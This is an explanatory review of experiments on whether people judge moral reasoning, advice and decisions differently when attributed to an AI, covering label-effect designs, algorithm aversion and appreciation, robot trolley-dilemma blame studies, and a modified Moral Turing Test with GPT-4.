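# Whether people judge the same moral reasoning differently when they think an AI produced it

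## What is being compared, and how experiments measure it

People now take moral questions to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have run experiments to find out whether readers judge the answers as they would if a human had written them. The experimenter usually shows people a moral argument, varies what they believe about its author, and measures how their responses change.

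*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used cases like this one: someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. Readers see four sentences of advice to keep the promise because doing so "reinforces trust and integrity, values that transcend any monetary gain". One reader believes that Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy, wrote the advice, while another believes that ChatGPT-4o did. GPT-4o actually wrote all the advice in the experiment. Because the wording is identical, if large groups of such readers respond differently, the difference is due to the name.

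### Reasons and verdicts

Moral reasoning means the reasons offered for or against an act on moral grounds, as distinct from the act itself or a verdict such as "Sell it to your uncle." A person may believe that no machine should ever decide who gets a donated kidney and still read a machine's argument about who should get it with an open mind. Much of the older research, on forecasts and moral decisions by machines, was about machines making decisions rather than offering reasons.

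Readers can also agree with a judgment but reject its justification. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, therefore asked two yes-or-no questions about each text, one about the judgment and one about the justification, and averaged the answers. Someone who would keep the promise to the uncle but finds the appeal to integrity unconvincing scores one half, as does someone who likes the reasons but would sell to the stranger.

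Many of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Utilitarian advice appeals to the best overall outcome, which here means saving five people instead of one, while deontological advice appeals to duties or rules, such as the rule against killing. People are less willing to endorse the sacrifice when they would have to push someone, though Garcia and colleagues caution that a refusal to push may be an emotional reaction rather than a principle.

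Landes and colleagues also object to trolley dilemmas because hardly anyone faces one. People are more likely to ask a chatbot about promises, relatives and money. The objection is fair, and a result from footbridge dilemmas needs to be tested on everyday problems before anyone relies on it there.

### Five things a label could change

The two readers of the laptop advice might differ in five ways. They might rate the argument itself differently, or place different amounts of trust in its author, Shields or ChatGPT. The advice might shift their own views of what the seller should do by different amounts. If the seller follows the advice and the family falls out, they might blame different parties, or blame the same party to different degrees. Finally, one reader might notice a mistake that the other misses. For example, some readers in the experiment saw advice for the opposite choice, which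 included the claim that "your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move", though nothing in the story supports it. Noticing such a mistake is error detection, which matters most in human review, where a person checks an AI system's decision or reasoning and can accept, change or reject it.

Researchers often measure one of these five outcomes and discuss another, which is risky because the outcomes can differ within a single experiment. In the laptop experiment, 189 British participants rated the advice about equally good whether it was attributed to a human or an AI, and the attribution made no detectable difference to their own answers. Yet they rated the human as the more reliable adviser. Whether people seem to discount moral advice from an AI could therefore depend on which of these outcomes is used.

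These outcomes can differ for ordinary reasons. A reader who already meant to keep the promise can admire the argument for keeping it without changing their mind. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured attitudes before and after reading because earlier research had found that ratings of political messages did not reliably track how far the messages changed minds. A reader who distrusts an author may also rate the whole text lower without reading any of it more closely. Blame differs even more from the other outcomes because it requires an act and usually a harm, so a rating of a four-sentence text cannot measure it.

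Even a change of mind is ambiguous, because it can come from deference or from weighing the reasons. Deference means adopting a conclusion because of who or what endorsed it. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases, for example, believe it because physicists say so. Landes and colleagues contrast this with a friend who talks you out of an expensive mountain bike by reminding you that your ride to work is five flat, paved miles. You can see the point for yourself, even if you don't think the friend knows anything about bikes. The two routes often mix, and both produce the same movement on a rating slider.

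A label experiment partly tests whether readers defer to authors they trust. If they do, the same advice should change their judgments more when it is attributed to the author they trust more. If it changes their judgments equally under both names, that is evidence against this kind of deference, but readers may still be deferring to any advice that sounds competent.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, readers rate texts by humans and by an AI without knowing which is which. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, where a representative sample of 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4. The text effect is the difference in how readers respond to human-written and AI-written texts when they do not know who wrote them. It depends on which model and which humans did the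 writing, because it reflects the length, polish, spelling and other features of those particular texts. A measurement of it therefore goes out of date quickly. It also does not measure how knowing the author would change readers' responses.

To measure the label's effect, experimenters give everyone the same text but randomly assign whether it is labeled "philosopher" or "ChatGPT". The two groups should then be alike in everything else, so if their judgments differ by more than chance would produce, the label caused the difference.

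The comparison works only if participants believe the label. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 92% of those who saw one did. The wording matters too, because a label can convey expertise as well as whether the author is a human or an AI. Shields had a doctorate, and Gallegos and colleagues contrasted a "policy expert" with an "expert AI model". Plainer labels, such as "written by a person" and "written by a chatbot", might produce a different result. An experiment that finds no difference may also have missed a small one. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 1,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap on a hundred-point scale. Smaller experiments can miss larger gaps.

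A fuller version of the design varies real and stated authorship independently, so it can measure the effect of the text separately from the effect of the label. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters had little preference between human and AI texts when they saw no labels. When labels were shown, they preferred the texts marked "Human Generated", even when the experimenters had deliberately swapped the labels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for relationship advice. Readers rated the AI-written advice higher overall, and believing that an AI wrote it did not lower their ratings as it usually does. They found more emotional empathy in the human-written advice, regardless of who they thought had written it.

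In the remaining design, readers see no label and guess whether a human or an AI wrote each answer. In 2024, Garcia and colleagues gave 230 people, nine in ten of them in the UK, a mixture of human and GPT-3.5 answers to moral and non-moral questions, and paid a small bonus for each correct guess. Readers agreed more with the AI's answers to dilemmas like the footbridge than with the human ones. Because their guesses were often wrong, they could also agree more with the answers they took to be human, and they did.

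The comparison by believed source is hard to interpret because researchers did not assign the beliefs at random. A reader may dislike an answer because it seems to be an AI's, or may decide it is an AI's because it is bad. Something in the text may also cause both the dislike and the guess. Garcia and colleagues found that cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" were associated with both disagreement and guesses of "AI". Unlike random labels, this design captures suspicion as it arises in ordinary reading, where most texts have no reliable label.

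### The label effect and its two parts

The label effect is the difference in response to one and the same text when experimenters attribute it to a human and when they attribute it to an AI:

label effect = mean rating under the human label − mean rating under the AI label

A positive number favours the human. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers score an argument on a seven-point scale and average 5.2 under a human label and 4.6 under an AI label. The label effect is 0.6. That could mean that readers mark AI work down, or that they mark human work up, and the two scores alone cannot separate these. A third group who see no label can help. If that group averages 4.9, then:

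human premium = 5.2 − 4.9 = 0.3

AI penalty = 4.9 − 4.6 = 0.3

The human premium is how much a human label raises the rating compared with unlabelled text, and the AI penalty is how much an AI label lowers it. The two always add up to the label effect. If the unlabelled group had averaged 5.2, the whole 0.6 label effect would have been AI penalty, and if it had averaged 4.6, the whole effect would have been human premium.

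In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) had about 1,200 people rate advertisements and campaign messages by professional writers and by ChatGPT-4. Readers who knew that a human expert had written a text were slightly more satisfied with it than readers who didn't know who wrote it, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Knowing that ChatGPT-4 had written a text made no detectable difference. Zhang and Gosline never misstated who wrote a text, so they measured the premium for human authorship only on human texts and the penalty for AI authorship only on AI texts. The two results therefore can't be added together to get the effect of changing the label on the same text.

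*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) found that readers penalized a sender for using AI but did not reward one for writing unaided. In November 2024, the study showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", such as a thank-you note or a job application, and asked what Alex was like. On a standardized scale, Alex scored 0.39 with readers who believed Alex had written the email unaided, 0.43 with readers who had no information about how it was written, and −0.94 with readers who believed a chatbot had written all of it. The penalty was large, but readers were rating a person who had passed off a chatbot's writing as their own, not an argument.

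The unlabelled group brings a difficulty of its own: people who see no author still assume one. When Gallegos and colleagues asked their unlabelled readers, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Zhu and Molnar offer a simple model of a reader in doubt. If *p* is the probability the reader gives to a human author, then:

rating in doubt = *p* × rating under the human label + (1 − *p*) × rating under the AI label

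In the invented example, setting *p* to one half gives 4.9, which is the unlabelled score. On this model, the premium is (1 − *p*) times the label effect, and the penalty is *p* times it. If readers began to assume that most unlabelled text was machine-made, *p* would fall, so the premium would grow and the penalty would shrink even if nobody's opinion of humans or AI changed.

Zhu and Molnar's readers partly fit the model. Those who were reminded that Alex might have used a chatbot scored Alex at 0.13, which implies that they put the chance at about 19%. Those without the reminder rated Alex as if there were no chance. Zhang and Gosline's result fits badly, because a premium with no penalty would mean that people in 2023 assumed unlabelled advertisements were AI work, which is hard to believe. The label effect is therefore more reliable than its division into premium and penalty, which depends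 partly on what people assumed in the year of the experiment.

Two older terms describe related effects. Algorithm aversion is relying on or trusting an algorithm less than a human whose performance or advice is as good or worse. Algorithm appreciation is giving the same advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* summarizes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. This finding is about choosing between a human and an AI, which readers don't do when they judge an argument they have already been given. It would predict aversion to AI advice about an uncle, because the subject is highly personal, but not how readers would judge the reasoning in that advice.

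### Harsher or more scrutinizing

Scrutiny means telling good reasoning from bad. The measure used here is sensitivity to reasoning quality, which is the gap between a reader's ratings of sound and of faulty reasoning. Lower ratings under an AI label may not be a sign that readers are being careful. The figures below, again invented, show two ways readers could respond to an AI label.

| Readers | Sound argument | Faulty argument | Average | Gap |
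|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| AI label, harsher | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| AI label, more scrutinizing | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The harsher readers rate every argument 0.6 lower, so the gap between the sound argument and the faulty one stays the same. The more scrutinizing readers lower their rating of only the faulty argument. Both groups average 4.4, so an experimenter who reported only averages would find a label effect of 0.6 for each and could not tell the groups apart. An experimenter who used only sound arguments would detect the harshness but not the scrutiny.

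A stricter judge can be less sensitive to the quality of reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), AI models graded online comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both sound and fallacious comments lower scores than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but its scores differed less between the two kinds.

To measure the gap, researchers must decide beforehand which arguments are faulty. This is easier in logic than in ethics, where a utilitarian and a deontologist may each regard the other's best argument as a mistake. A fair test of how closely people scrutinize moral reasoning therefore needs flaws that both would recognize, such as a contradiction or a confident but unsupported claim about someone's feelings.

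## Earlier experiments on forecasts and moral decisions by machines

Research before ChatGPT suggested two opposite expectations about how people would judge AI moral reasoning. One is that people will rate a machine's reasoning lower because they distrust machines, especially on moral questions. The other is that people will accept it too readily because they think computers are good at working things out. Some experiments support each expectation, though few of them showed people any reasoning.

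### Losing faith in a model that makes mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from work on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants read short files on real past applicants, with items such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how well each applicant had gone on to do, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model, which was a formula fitted to the records of past students, made the same predictions from the same kind of file.

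Before any money was at stake, one group watched the model forecast the percentiles of 15 applicants and saw the true percentile after each forecast. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets, and a control group saw no forecasts. Everyone then moved on to ten more applicants, with a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would count.

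People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's with the business students, and 90–97% larger when the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people had seen, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Across all five studies, which had 2,367 participants, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human perform saw the model do better. Even among people who had seen the model do better, willingness to bet on it fell by a statistically significant amount in three of the four studies. Watching a human make mistakes, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

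Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on average on a five-point scale, while those who had seen the model make forecasts rated it at 2.49. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had made none and 2.47 among people who had made 15 and seen the results, a difference that could be due to chance.

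Disappointment seems to explain part of this. In the larger airline study, people who had seen nothing expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. They expected to place about 17 themselves, and people managed about 2. Those who had watched the model expected it to get 15, which was still far too high. But disappointment can't explain all of it. Among participants who still thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it err bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

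Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. This may explain why a mistake counted against the model more than against a person, since participants could expect the person to fix the error and the model to keep making it. The questions behind this explanation were only exploratory. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a later explanation from Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who argue that people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts in return for a higher chance of very good ones, and so turn to human forecasters, whose accuracy varies more. The 2015 data fit this poorly, since people in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to get the answer exactly right.

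### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

People in those studies lost faith in the model after seeing its errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, looked at what people do before they have seen any errors. They asked 202 participants to guess the weight of a man in a photograph, who weighed 164 pounds. The participants then received advice that he weighed 163 pounds and could revise their guess.

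The advice was the average of 415 guesses from an earlier experiment, so Logg and colleagues could describe it truthfully in two ways. Half the participants read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. The outcome was the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

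weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1. Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds and the advice is 163. A second guess of 152 moves 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice and scores 0.45, the experiment's average for advice labeled as an algorithm's. A second guess of 149 moves 6 of the 20 pounds and scores 0.30, the average for advice labeled as coming from people. For this participant, the label would change the second guess by three pounds.

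The same thing happened with other tasks, including one about romantic attraction, which Logg and colleagues chose as the most subjective they could think of.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice, algorithm label | Weight on advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
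| The photograph again, with a single person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues showed 119 academics in the field the materials of the attraction experiment and offered better odds of winning $100 for more accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. People actually gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by nearly as much.

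When 403 people chose whose estimate would set their bonus in the airline task, 88% preferred the algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. That attachment can't explain all the results of the 2015 studies, because in one of them people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and they were still less willing to choose the model after seeing it make mistakes.

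"Appreciation" also overstates how much people relied on the algorithm. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice pooled the estimates of 314 people. To be accurate, participants should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. On average, they moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source.

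The two sets of results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent. Together, the experiments suggest that people start out willing to use an algorithm for a numerical question but become less willing after they see it fail.

### When people prefer the machine

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment. People readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends, for example. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu says that aversion follows if either condition fails. Where a condition failed, people favoured the human by 0.50 standard deviations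 on average, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

Another meta-analysis from the same year found a weaker tendency. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research and found an average of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. This average includes the situations in which people like AI, which the larger figure leaves out. They argue that resistance to AI is often a product of how researchers study it. Responses also varied with the domain and with what the experimenters called the AI, so an average over consumer experiments is a poor guide to any particular moral question.

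Qin and Lu's rule is more useful, but it is hard to apply to ethics. Rules for allocating donated kidneys, for example, have to treat strangers alike, so people might not want much personal treatment there. The rule's prediction would then depend on whether people think a machine is capable of moral judgment at all, and many would say it isn't.

### Machines that make moral decisions

In nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Dinerstein, in *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines*, describes the medical case as an operation to correct paralysis that carried a 5% risk of death, and the military case as a drone attack that would injure or kill civilians.

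Fear of mistakes can't fully explain the objection. In two of Bigman and Gray's studies, people were averse to the machine's decision even though it turned out well, so they seem to have minded that a machine was deciding at all. People in the forecasting experiments had a practical reason to care about errors, because they would have lost money by sticking with a bad forecaster.

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. People may consider a computer very good at calculating and still unfit to make decisions about a patient's life, because it doesn't know what losing a life is like. Bigman and Gray also expected morality to differ from other domains because people hold moral convictions strongly and emotion plays a large part in them.

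Part of the evidence for this explanation is a mediation analysis, in which the view that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel accounted for some of the aversion. That is suggestive, but the aversion could also lead people to hold that view. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine ordering a drone strike might give "it can't feel anything" as a reason.

A better test is to change how people see the machine and check whether they object less. Bigman and Gray briefly tried limiting the machine to an advisory role, making it seem more capable of experience, and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

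These studies also date from 2018, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. Someone who has since talked through a family quarrel with a chatbot may think it understands more than people then thought a hospital computer did. The explanation could therefore be right even if the amount of aversion has changed.

### One dilemma, two norms

People are averse to machines making moral decisions, but whether they judge a machine more harshly than a person depends on what the machine chose.

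Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments with 316 participants in 2015. Scheutz and Malle explain that the team wrote a new version of the trolley dilemma to compare a human and a robot directly in a situation where norms conflict. The agent could do nothing and let four people die, or sacrifice one person to save them. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

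*Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reported three more studies with further evidence that, in the same dilemma, people blame a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, and a human more for acting than for doing nothing. Participants appeared to have a mechanical robot in mind, so the result may not apply to chatbots. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared participants in Japan and the United States. The two groups differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents and in the norms they applied, but both put more blame on robots that failed to intervene.

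The trolley dilemma can't show that people want robots to be utilitarians, because the agent who saves more people is always the one who acts. Participants might want robots to count lives, or they might just want robots to act when someone is in danger.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* removed the option of doing nothing. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, the agent had to choose between rescuing one innocent victim of an accident and rescuing two people who were to blame for it. People judged a robot more favourably when it saved the one innocent person. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. So people want a robot to consider who deserves rescue, not only how many it can save, at least when it has to rescue somebody.

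César Hidalgo and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale in their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*. They ran more than 80 randomized experiments on how people react to the actions of humans and machines, according to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). They concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

Suppose a nurse and a triage program each send a patient home without a proper check, and both patients recover anyway. People would judge the program fairly well because nothing bad happened, but they might still criticise the nurse for not caring enough to look. If both had checked carefully and the patients had still died, the nurse's good intentions would count in her favour, while the program would have no good intentions to consider.

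This is compatible with the rescue experiments. Whether the victims caused the accident doesn't depend on the robot's intentions. A robot that saves the innocent person produces a fairer outcome, so people who judge it only by outcomes can still approve.

### Verdicts where people hesitate

In these dilemmas, participants judge an agent's action. An AI can also judge what somebody else did, which is closer to giving moral advice. Such verdicts are difficult to study, since people may like or dislike one simply because they agree or disagree with it.

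*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports two experiments from 2026 that got around this with a case on which most people have no firm view. An employee refuses to help a colleague who has a reputation for behaving selfishly. The refusal could be fair treatment of a free rider or petty revenge. When asked whether it was good or bad, most participants answered near the middle of the scale.

In the first experiment, participants then saw either a human or an AI manager call the refusal good or bad. They accepted negative verdicts slightly less than positive ones, but whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

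In the second experiment, participants saw two evaluators disagree about the same refusal. Some saw a human and an AI, some saw two humans and some saw two AIs. Participants sided with the AI when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They showed no clear preference when the human approved and the AI condemned it, or when both evaluators were of the same kind.

The experimenters take this as evidence against a general preference for AI, since that should have appeared whichever way the AI ruled. They tentatively suggest that a human who approves of the refusal seems to be endorsing retaliation, while an AI that approves seems to be applying a rule. They did not measure what intentions participants inferred from the verdicts. The suggestion also fits poorly with the results for the pair of AIs, because if approval is more acceptable from an AI, participants should have leaned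 towards the approving AI there too.

Two small general preferences would produce the same pattern. If people leaned 0.2 points towards the kinder verdict and 0.2 points towards an AI (invented figures), the two preferences would add up to 0.4 when the AI approved and the human condemned. They would cancel out when the human approved and the AI condemned. When both evaluators were human or both were AIs, only the 0.2 for kindness would remain. An experiment that could detect a difference of 0.4 but not 0.2 would therefore find a preference only when the AI approved and the human condemned. The slight reluctance to accept negative verdicts in the first experiment fits this explanation, so the results don't rule out a mild general preference for AI.

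People come to most moral questions with opinions. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore studied how such opinions affect people's judgements of an AI. In three experiments with 804 participants, an AI detected statistical anomalies that might point to human prejudice in politically charged settings such as LGBTQ+ rights. How much people trusted the AI and how fair they thought it was depended partly on their feelings about AI in general and partly on whether the verdict suited their own values. The two influences were about equally strong and often worked against each other, so someone who is suspicious of AI may still welcome its verdict when it supports their side. Experiments on moral advice therefore have to vary both what the advice recommends and who gives it, or researchers may mistake agreement with the advice for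 trust in its author.

### From bare outputs to written reasons

Logg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga that comes close to testing how people judge a machine's reasoning. People considering logic problems read an argument about the answer. They agreed with the same argument more when it came from an "expert system", a program that applies rules taken from specialists, than when it came from a human. A year later, Dijkstra found that people kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes.

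That is a label effect on reasoning in the machine's favour, and it suggests that people don't always stop relying on a machine after it makes a mistake. But people expect computers to be good at logic, and a logic problem has a right answer. People who would trust a program with a logic problem may not trust it to judge whether a promise to an uncle outweighs $100.

Another reason to expect arguments to work differently from forecasts is that readers can assess an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote it. The advice in the photograph experiment was only a number. Participants had little to go on except the source when judging whether 163 pounds was a good estimate, so any extra movement towards the algorithm came from deference. The advice to keep the promise to the uncle, by contrast, included reasons. If readers assess those reasons, the stated source should matter less than it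 did in the forecasting experiments. Readers are probably paying little attention to the reasons if the source matters just as much.

The forecasting results on errors are harder to apply to moral advice. Participants saw the true answer after each forecast, so they did not have to work out that the model was wrong. Moral advice comes with no such feedback, so readers can lose confidence in an AI's argument only if they find the flaw themselves. The 2015 studies did not test whether people are better at finding flaws in a machine's work than in a person's.

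These experiments suggest what might happen once a reader has found a flaw. Suppose two readers both notice the unsupported claim that the uncle "will likely understand", and one of them believes ChatGPT wrote it. If people judge machines more harshly for errors, that reader will mark the advice down further. The AI label would then widen the gap between ratings of sound and faulty arguments, which would look like closer scrutiny even though both readers spotted the same mistake. To distinguish harsher judgment from closer scrutiny, an experimenter has to ask readers what is wrong with the argument as well as how good it is.

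Bigman and Gray's results are more relevant to trust than to the quality of an argument. Their participants objected to a machine making the decision, but people can do that and still be open to its arguments. If seeing an AI as lacking a mind affects how people respond to its written advice, it should first affect how much they trust the adviser, perhaps most when the advice depends on understanding how someone feels. An AI that writes advice also has the advisory role that Bigman and Gray tested as a way to make machines more acceptable.

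The trolley experiments lead to a more specific prediction that an AI label should affect judgments of utilitarian and deontological advice differently. The direction of the difference is hard to guess, because readers who expect machines to favour the sacrifice may find utilitarian advice from an AI fitting or may dismiss it as just what a machine would say. Blame for pulling a lever is also weak evidence of how people will rate an adviser who only recommends pulling it.

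Averaging ratings across types of moral advice could hide an effect of the AI label. If the label raised ratings of utilitarian advice by 0.3 points and lowered ratings of deontological advice by the same amount, the average would show no effect.

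## Moral explanations rated without knowing who wrote them

Experimenters can hide who wrote a moral explanation so that readers' opinions of AI don't affect how they judge it. Aharoni and colleagues did this in a 2024 experiment in which they showed US adults pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. An undergraduate had written one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, had written the other. Participants judged which was better before anyone mentioned AI, and then tried to identify the one GPT-4 had written.

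### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if people who question it can't tell its answers from a human's. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a Moral Turing Test, in which the questions are about morality. They noted that a machine might fail this test because people could recognize it by its better moral reasoning. In their comparative version, the judge decides which answers are morally better instead of which are the machine's, and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the human's.

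Aharoni and colleagues ran modified forms of both tests. Participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, which made the tests easier for GPT-4, since a longer conversation gives people more chances to spot a machine. But the researchers didn't tell GPT-4 to pass as human. They wanted to copy the way most people use a chatbot, asking one question and reading one answer.

### Ten pairs of explanations

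Five of the ten acts were moral wrongs, such as punching a pizza delivery boy, and five only broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In one of the moral cases, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint.

The student answered that the man hurt an innocent person, who would be deeply affected whether or not the gun went off, and that the man's intentions were bad from the start because he robbed someone hard-working to feed an addiction. GPT-4's answer was that the man used force to threaten the passerby's life, which violated the passerby's right to safety and autonomy, and that spending the stolen money on drugs would continue a cycle of addiction and harm.

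For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. They could also state no preference. GPT-4's lead on a question is the number of pairs on which a participant chose GPT-4 minus the number on which they chose the student. There were ten pairs, so the largest possible lead is 10. The table shows the average leads among the 286 participants who remained after exclusions (the figure in the paper's abstract is 299).

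| Quality | GPT-4's average lead | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | Yes |
| More rational | 2.40 | Yes |
| Agreed with more | 2.10 | Yes |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | Yes |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | Yes |
| Fairer | 1.12 | Yes |
| A better person | 1.08 | Yes |
| Less emotional | 0.34 | No |
| Less biased | 0.21 | No |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | No |

GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. It did best on intelligence and rationality and had no advantage in compassion. The overall effect was large by the usual standards because most participants favored GPT-4, but their preference was modest, with a median lead of 1.4 pairs out of ten across all ten qualities. The preference was stronger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention.

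When the experimenters asked who had written the answers, 153 participants said undergraduates and only seven said that some came from a machine. So when participants called GPT-4's answers more trustworthy, nearly all of them thought they were judging a human author.

This weakens one of the conclusions of Aharoni and colleagues, who warn that people might accept questionable advice uncritically if they regard AI systems as more virtuous and trustworthy. That could happen, but these participants had not said that they trusted an AI. When later asked how willing they would be to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice, they averaged 2.38 on a five-point scale, below the midpoint of "somewhat". The researchers also did not include bad advice among the answers to see whether participants would accept it.

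### Picking out the machine

The experimenters then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, showed them the pairs again, and asked them to guess which one. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but about 71% of the guesses were right. Accuracy ranged from 82% for a case about trying on a shirt in a store to 58% for one about setting a fire. The fire case was the only one where participants did not reliably beat chance. Eighty percent of participants guessed right more than half the time.

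GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary Moral Turing Test with the same answers that had passed the comparative one. Participants chose from a list of differences they had noticed between the human and computer answers:

| Difference noticed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Word choice | 70% |
| Length | 70% |
| How emotional the explanation was | 58% |
| How rational it was | 48% |
| Clarity | 40% |
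| Variety of reasons | 40% |
| Grammar | 37% |

In their own words, 68% described the machine's answers at least once as more rational or less emotional. Participants gave all these reasons after learning that a machine was involved, so the reasons may not be what guided their guesses.

Aharoni and colleagues' results offer little support for their suggestion that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for the moral wrongs, so if quality had been the main clue, its answers should have been easier to identify in those cases. But participants identified them slightly more often in the cases about convention (73% against 70%). The difference is small, but length and wording are simpler explanations of how participants recognized the answers.

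### Style or substance

GPT-4 may have given better reasons, or it may only have written better. The experimenters took some care to be fair to the students. They collected answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and had trained raters choose the best ones, but used GPT-4's first answer to each question. They also corrected grammar on both sides and cut phrases like "In my opinion". Still, the students were beginners, and people with years of training in ethics might have done better.

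A more serious problem is that GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324, even though the experimenters had told GPT-4 to be direct and stay under 600. GPT-4's shortest answer was longer than the average student answer. Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match the lengths exactly because they wanted answers typical of GPT-4. That is reasonable for studying how people respond to a chatbot, but it means some of the preference could be for longer answers.

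*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply published in the same journal as the experiment, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its writing style. The gunpoint case makes this plausible. Both answers condemn the man for what he did to the victim and for what he planned to do with the money. But "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" sounds more educated than "he hurt an innocent man", so a reader could easily think its writer was more intelligent without having found a better argument.

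Style and substance are also hard to separate in this case. GPT-4 mentions a right to autonomy, a moral consideration that the student never raises, so its wording adds to the argument as well as the tone. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that readers use word choice to work out what a text means, and therefore how good it is.

To test this directly, an editor could rewrite the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's, and readers could rate both rewrites and both originals. If the ratings depended on the style and not the reasons, the reply would be right.

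If style fully explains why participants preferred GPT-4's answers, their ratings would not be evidence that GPT-4 reasoned better about morality than the students did. Participants would still have preferred its answers, and that matters because people who consult a chatbot get its prose along with its reasons. Bad advice would also be a greater concern, because polished prose could make weak reasons look strong.

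### The Ethicist

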